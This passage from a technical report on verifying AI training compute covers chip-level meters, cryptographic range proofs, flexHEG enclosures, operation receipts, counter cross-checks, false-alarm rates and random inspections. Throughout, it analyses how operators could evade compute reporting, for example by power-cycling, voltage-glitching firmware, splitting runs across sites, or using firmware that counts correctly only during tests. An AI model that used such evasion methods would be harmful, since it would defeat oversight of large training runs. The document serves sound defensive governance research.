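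Reporting less often is a simple way to protect the developer. Monthly totals hide when each experiment ran and blend together jobs that share a cluster. But they do little to hide a run that fills the cluster for three months, which is probably the run the developer most wants to keep secret. They also make short undeclared jobs harder to notice, because a seven-hour job takes up 29% of a day but only 1% of a month.

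Rounding also hides little unless it is drastic. If the chip rounded the operation and link totals in the worked example to one significant figure, 6.3×10^24 would become 6×10^24 and 2.8×10^17 would become 3×10^17. The verifier would then infer 75 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens, both within 11% of the true values.

Rounded to the nearest power of ten, the link total would reveal only that the model has between 8 and 79 billion parameters. That protects the developer much better, but an operator could then change the true link total by up to a factor of ten without changing the reported one. Checking operations against link bytes would then usually miss a report with half the operations removed.

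Even mild rounding weakens the energy check. If the chip reported operations and energy to the nearest 10%, each could be off by up to 5%. In the earlier A100 example, the verifier would have to accept up to 2.42 pJ per operation instead of 2.19, and the operator could hide 34% of the work instead of 27%.

Random noise has a different weakness, which is that it averages out over time. If each daily ratio had an independent error of 20%, the average over 100 days would be accurate to about 2%.

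### Releasing only the result of a check

The chip could also keep exact totals, test them itself and release only a pass or a fail. *ShadowScope* (2025) suggests that the hardware for this need not slow the chip much. In its design, small units in each processor block count events, and a validator elsewhere on the GPU compares the counts with a reference for the expected program. The comparison runs alongside the program, and most of the delay comes from moving the samples across the chip. *ShadowScope* looks for interference with a GPU's work, but the checks in a compute report could run in a similar way, perhaps on a dedicated processor inside the chip.

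A check on exact totals can be as strict inside the chip as outside, and it keeps the byte counts hidden from the verifier. But the verifier can't investigate a failed check, because a single pass-or-fail bit doesn't show whether the cause was a false report, an unusual but honest program or an outdated estimate of energy per operation. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per chip per day, a cluster of 2,000 chips would produce 20 false alarms a day. If the developer has to open the records to explain each one, it loses much of its privacy.

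The two parties would also have to fix the checks before the run starts. If the verifier could choose a new limit after each answer, it could keep asking whether the link total is above or below the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten such questions would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range.

### Proofs about hidden totals

A pass or fail result from the chip is reliable only if the program that produced it is. Cryptography makes it possible to check the arithmetic without trusting that program. For each total, the chip would sign and publish a commitment, a number that fixes the total's value without revealing it. The operator could then produce a range proof, which shows that a hidden value lies within stated limits.

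This suits the energy check, because some types of commitment can be added together without opening them. To prove that the energy per operation lies between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, the operator has to show that

E − 1.10 × N ≥ 0

2.19 × N − E ≥ 0

with E in picojoules. The verifier combines the commitments to E and N to get commitments to the two left-hand sides, after scaling the coefficients to whole numbers. The operator then proves that neither hidden value is negative. Similarly, proving that 10^25 − N is above zero shows that the run is below the EU threshold without revealing how far below.

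The full energy equation works the same way, because it only adds fixed multiples of the totals. If the developer also wants to hide the batch size, the link check needs a more complicated proof, because it then multiplies two hidden numbers. Either proof should take very little compute compared with the training run, because it covers only a handful of totals, not the training itself.

Range proofs on exact totals don't weaken the checks they cover, but they can't reveal an anomaly that nobody thought to test for. They also don't prove that the totals are true, so the totals must be committed close to the counters, before the operator's software can alter them.

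The verifier also needs realistic limits to put into the proofs, and the best source would be readings from many honest operators. *Penrose* (2025) proposes a way to profile GPUs across a large fleet while hiding which applications each user runs. These anonymous statistics could help establish the normal range of energy per operation without exposing anyone's model, though they couldn't show which developer had crossed a threshold.

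Commitments also let a verifier inspect a few details later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies this idea to network traffic. Taps record hashes of the data on every wire leaving a data centre, and an auditor can later demand the data behind a particular hash. That data goes to a facility that checks it without releasing it.

A chip could commit to its detailed readings for every hour in the same way, and the verifier could open a random sample of those hours. If 10% of the hours contain a falsification that the full readings would expose, opening 30 hours gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 26%.

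## Building a tamper-resistant multi-counter meter into the chip

Commitments and range proofs are no help if an operator alters a total before the chip commits to it. Several groups have proposed hardware to prevent this.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small additional processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It then signs claims about the work, such as that a model took fewer than a given number of operations. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

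One way to build the enclosure is to run a mesh of fine wires through its walls and monitor their electrical resistance. Cutting the mesh changes the resistance, and the device then erases its signing key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also describe a simpler, tamper-evident enclosure that only leaves marks for an inspector to find. They consider this enough for verifying past work. Either kind has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today.

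The guarantee processor could read the chip's memory contents, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power draw. Together these cover all the quantities in a compute report. How much a verifier can trust each reading depends on where the processor is. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it in the network card, which outside companies could replace without redesigning the AI chip. But an H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with other GPUs over NVLink, and only 128 GB per second over the route to the network card. So a processor in the card would miss most of the traffic inside a server, and it would have to rely on the AI chip for the operation count.

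### Operation counts as receipts

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to add up operations across a cluster. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with one entry per chip and works as follows:

1. The operator switches the chip off and on to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, like a receipt.
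3. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

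Receipts could expose the run that an operator split among three sites, each truthfully reporting 4×10^24 operations. If the sites exchanged model updates through their guarantee processors, the finished model's receipt would list the chips at all three sites and show the total of 1.2×10^25 operations. An operator might instead disguise one session's results as training data for the next. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to have inspected incoming data or seen its hash months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per session and a three-month delay, a run of 10^27 operations split this way would take well over two years.

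The log could add too much traffic in large clusters. It needs about 28 bytes per chip, or 28 MB for a million chips, which Petrie and Aarne consider small beside the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. But as a ring grows, each message gets smaller and the log gets larger. In the earlier ring of 2,000 GPUs, each message carries 70 MB of gradients and the log would add 56 KB. In a ring of 100,000, each message would carry 1.4 MB of gradients and the log would add 2.8 MB. Chips in large clusters would have to send the log less often or combine the entries for groups of chips.

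Receipts can also miss work. If a chip generates only synthetic samples that the developer discards, it never sends its results, so its operations never enter another chip's log, although the Commission counts them. Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. O'Gara and colleagues, discussing limits on cluster size, warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. A compromised guarantee processor could similarly pass on data without its log.

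Receipts also don't show whether a chip's own count is right. Petrie and Aarne leave open whether that count comes from performance counters, the instructions or an estimate based on power.

### Meters in a trusted execution environment

O'Gara and colleagues propose keeping the meter on the AI chip. The readings would go to a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose programs and data the chip's owner cannot alter. The chip would sign the readings with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the verifier would check the signature with the matching public key.

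The proposed meters count arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use, memory traffic and traffic leaving the chip. Today's performance counters already record much of this, but users can reset them. A secure meter must prevent resets and keep its total when power is lost. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total to it about once an hour. A capacitor would supply enough energy for a final save when the power fails.

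If an operator disabled the capacitor and cut the power every 59 minutes, the saved total would never rise. To compensate, the chip could round the total up at every start. To close the gap completely, an A100 would have to add a full hour at peak fp16 speed, or 1.1×10^18 operations, which would penalise honest operators for every unplanned restart.

Rahman and Tajdari set out what their training detector would need if the operator owned the hardware:

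| Protection | What it does | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Protected read path | Delivers readings through hardware or firmware that the operator can't alter | A modified driver returns false values |
| Signed telemetry | Ties each signed reading to a fresh random number | The operator replays a recording of permitted work |
| Verified monitoring software | Proves which program and classifier are running | The operator installs a classifier that labels everything as inference |

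These protections cover a reading only after it leaves the sensor. If someone has altered a GPU's shunt resistor, the false power reading passes through all three unchanged and arrives with a valid signature.

### Do the proposals check one counter against another?

None of these proposals specifies a consistency check between counters. Petrie and Aarne come closest, suggesting that power be used to test whether other readings are consistent and noting that an attacker would have to falsify several independent sources to avoid detection. But they give no equation or tolerance for the check, and no procedure for when it fails. Their research plan still lists as an open question whether power or timing could corroborate a declared computation.

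O'Gara and colleagues do propose cross-checks, but between anti-tamper defences, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't test reported totals.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to test the declared work directly. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample of the AI chip's results and check that they match. Ideally, the guarantee processor would be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 processor blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. Recomputation can show that a declared multiplication happened, which no ratio between totals can do, but it doesn't by itself rule out undeclared work.

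### What attestation changes

If attestation works, the verifier knows that a reading came from a genuine chip running approved firmware. The remaining errors would come mostly from faulty counters, firmware bugs and physical changes to individual sensors. Cross-checks are good at finding these errors because they usually affect only one reading. For example, an operation counter that misses one of an A100's 108 processor blocks reads 0.9% low, and an accurate count of issuing cycles would reveal the difference.

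Attestation can also fail. In a voltage-glitch attack, the attacker disturbs the chip's power supply while the chip checks the firmware's signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept altered firmware. If that firmware handles every counter, it can change them all together. Grid operators' checks also miss this kind of coordinated falsification.

| What the attacker controls | Readings the attacker can change | Can cross-checks on the chip help? |
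|---|---|---|
| One sensor or counter | One | Yes, if the other readings determine its value |
| The path shared by all counters | All on that chip | No |
| The firmware or signing key | All on that chip | No |
| The keys that approve firmware updates | All on every chip | No |

Separate paths would make an attack harder. In the earlier example with five counters, an operator had to alter at least three to hide a large cut in operations. Falsifying reports from 10,000 chips would therefore take at least 30,000 alterations if each counter had its own protection. If one processor collects and signs all the readings, as in the designs above, 10,000 alterations are enough, however many counters each chip has. An energy meter outside is more useful against an attack on that processor than another counter inside the enclosure.

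### Checks on the chip or at the verifier

A chip can test exact readings every second without disclosing them, and it can stop work when a check fails. However, anyone who replaces the firmware controls both the readings and the test. An operator who owns the chip can also run thousands of unusual programs to find which ones pass. The chip can't compare its readings with those of neighbouring chips or the rack's meter on its own.

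A verifier can make both comparisons. It can also change its limits without updating any chips and then apply the new limits to old reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest rechecking old logs this way to deter operators who want to stay undetected, because an evasion that works today might be detected later. However, the verifier needs the totals, which reduces privacy.

It makes sense to split the checks between the chip and the verifier. The chip can test fixed relations, such as operations against issuing cycles, because those depend only on its design. Energy limits depend on the program and will need revision as researchers learn more, so they are better kept at the verifier, where an attack on the chip can't change them.

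### What another counter costs

A counter has to cover every circuit that could do the work. If an A100's operation counter left out the ordinary cores, an operator could run 19.5 trillion fp32 operations per second on them, about 6% of the chip's fp16 peak, without increasing the count. If it left out int8 operations, the operator could run them uncounted on the tensor cores at twice the fp16 speed. The counter also has to include each new numeric format.

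A counter can wrap around between reports if its register is too small. A 64-bit register can count to 1.8×10^19, which an A100 at peak fp16 speed reaches in 16.4 hours, so a daily report could miss an entire cycle. Petrie and Aarne's receipts avoid this by allowing 96 bits for each chip's count.

The extra circuits probably wouldn't take up much space on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites a design for 10,000 licence-checking blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A set of counters would be a different circuit, but the comparison suggests that chip space isn't the main obstacle.

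Calibration is harder, because energy per operation varies with the chip model, the voltage and the individual chip. Transistors also slow with age, and a chip that compensates by raising its voltage by 2% uses about 4% more switching energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues' 60 test versions took about 1.5 seconds each, so repeating them at five clock speeds would take under eight minutes. Doing this on 100,000 chips would use about 12,500 chip-hours, or 0.5% of one day's capacity. Someone has to supervise the calibration, because an operator who made the chips use extra energy during it would get looser limits afterwards. Counts of operations and issuing cycles don't need energy calibration, which is another reason to add a cycle counter first.

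Other chip designs may need different counters. Groq's inference chip keeps its working data in on-chip memory, so a counter for external memory would record almost nothing.

Limits stored on the chip go out of date, and changing them requires a firmware update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive an update about every three months. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips accept an update only if enough approved parties have signed it, so that no single government could loosen the checks. But this signature requirement makes a bad limit slower to correct. O'Gara and colleagues point out that each additional reading gives an attacker another target.

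### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose 100,000 chips each send a report every day, and an honest report has a 0.1% chance of failing a check. The expected number of false alarms is

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 per day

or 36,500 per year. If each takes an hour to investigate, the verifier needs 13 people working eight hours a day on false alarms alone. Five independent checks with the same error rate would produce about 500 alarms a day.

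A false alarm therefore must not trigger the enclosure's tamper response. If that response permanently disabled the chip, an honest operator would lose about 31% of its chips to false alarms in a year.

Loosening the limits reduces false alarms but lets larger falsifications go undetected. If the check's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, a 0.1% alarm rate means tolerating readings up to 15.5% too high. Limiting false alarms to one a day across all 100,000 chips would mean tolerating 21%. The verifier could also keep the 15.5% limit and wait for alarms on two consecutive days. Only about one chip in a million would fail both times if the errors were independent from day to day, but a chip whose calibration is wrong will fail every day.

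As in the rack-meter comparison, pooling the reports of many chips averages out independent errors but not shared ones, such as a wrong calibration for the chip model. The table shows how far a pooled reading must exceed its expected value to trigger an alarm, with the alarm rate held at 0.1% per pool.

| Chips in the pool | Independent errors of 5% | Independent errors of 5% plus a shared error of 2% |
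|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 16.6% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.15% | 6.2% |

When both kinds of error are present, pooling 100 chips gives nearly all the possible benefit. If the operator cuts the reported operations by 10% on every chip, the apparent energy per operation rises by 11%, which is too little to trigger a typical single-chip alarm but enough to trigger a pooled one. If the operator instead halves the reported count on 1% of the chips, the cluster's average energy per operation rises by only 0.5%. Pooling would miss this but single-chip checks would easily catch it, so the verifier needs both.

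In a large training run, the shared error can be much more than 2%, because the chips run the same program on similar data and often at similar clock speeds. Averaging over 100,000 chips therefore doesn't narrow the fp16 energy range, and the operator in the earlier A100 example could still hide 27% of the work. Shared errors can also cause thousands of alarms at once, for instance after a firmware update that changes how the chips calculate energy.

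### How close the designs are

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four readiness levels, which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power and doesn't count operations. Ansari favours an enclosed guarantee processor for high-assurance international verification. Existing performance counters might be enough for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies, although Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary.

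The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about modifying existing machines, which they think could take two to four years if integration goes smoothly.

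Some supporting technology is advancing faster than the meters. Nvidia already offers a confidential computing mode that covers eight GPUs, whereas Ansari describes the technology as limited to one GPU at a time. Ansari also notes that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari have since done so, but they still treat building the protected hardware as unsolved.

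### A simpler meter with inspections

The verifier could require less of the chip and rely more on inspections, which Ansari rates as deployable now. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure meters and a small module that signs their readings might be enough, without a full trusted execution environment. A tamper-evident seal would protect the meter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and other tamper-evident methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, compared with 10 to 40 to design an open guarantee processor and about 24 to build a system that logs and checks declared operations.

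Random inspection works well when an operator has to tamper with many chips. To make a run of 1.2×10^25 operations look like 10^25, the operator has to hide a sixth of the work. If the chips all do equal work, this means tampering with at least a sixth of them, because a chip can't hide more than it did. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 25 is

1 − (5/6)^25 = 99%

if the inspectors recognise every altered chip. If they recognise only one in five, they need to inspect 136 chips for the same chance. The calculation doesn't apply to receipts, since a few altered chips could be enough to separate the logs of two clusters.

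Repairs complicate inspections. At the failure rate given earlier, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 48 failures a day, and technicians may have to break seals to fix them. Inspectors would need a reliable record of every repair so that an operator couldn't pass off tampering as maintenance.

A firmware attack might leave no physical marks, but inspectors could look for one by running a multiplication with a known number of operations on each sampled chip and comparing that number with the chip's count. Altered firmware might detect the test and count correctly until the inspectors leave, as Volkswagen's engine software behaved differently during emissions tests. The inspectors would need to make the test look like the chip's ordinary work.
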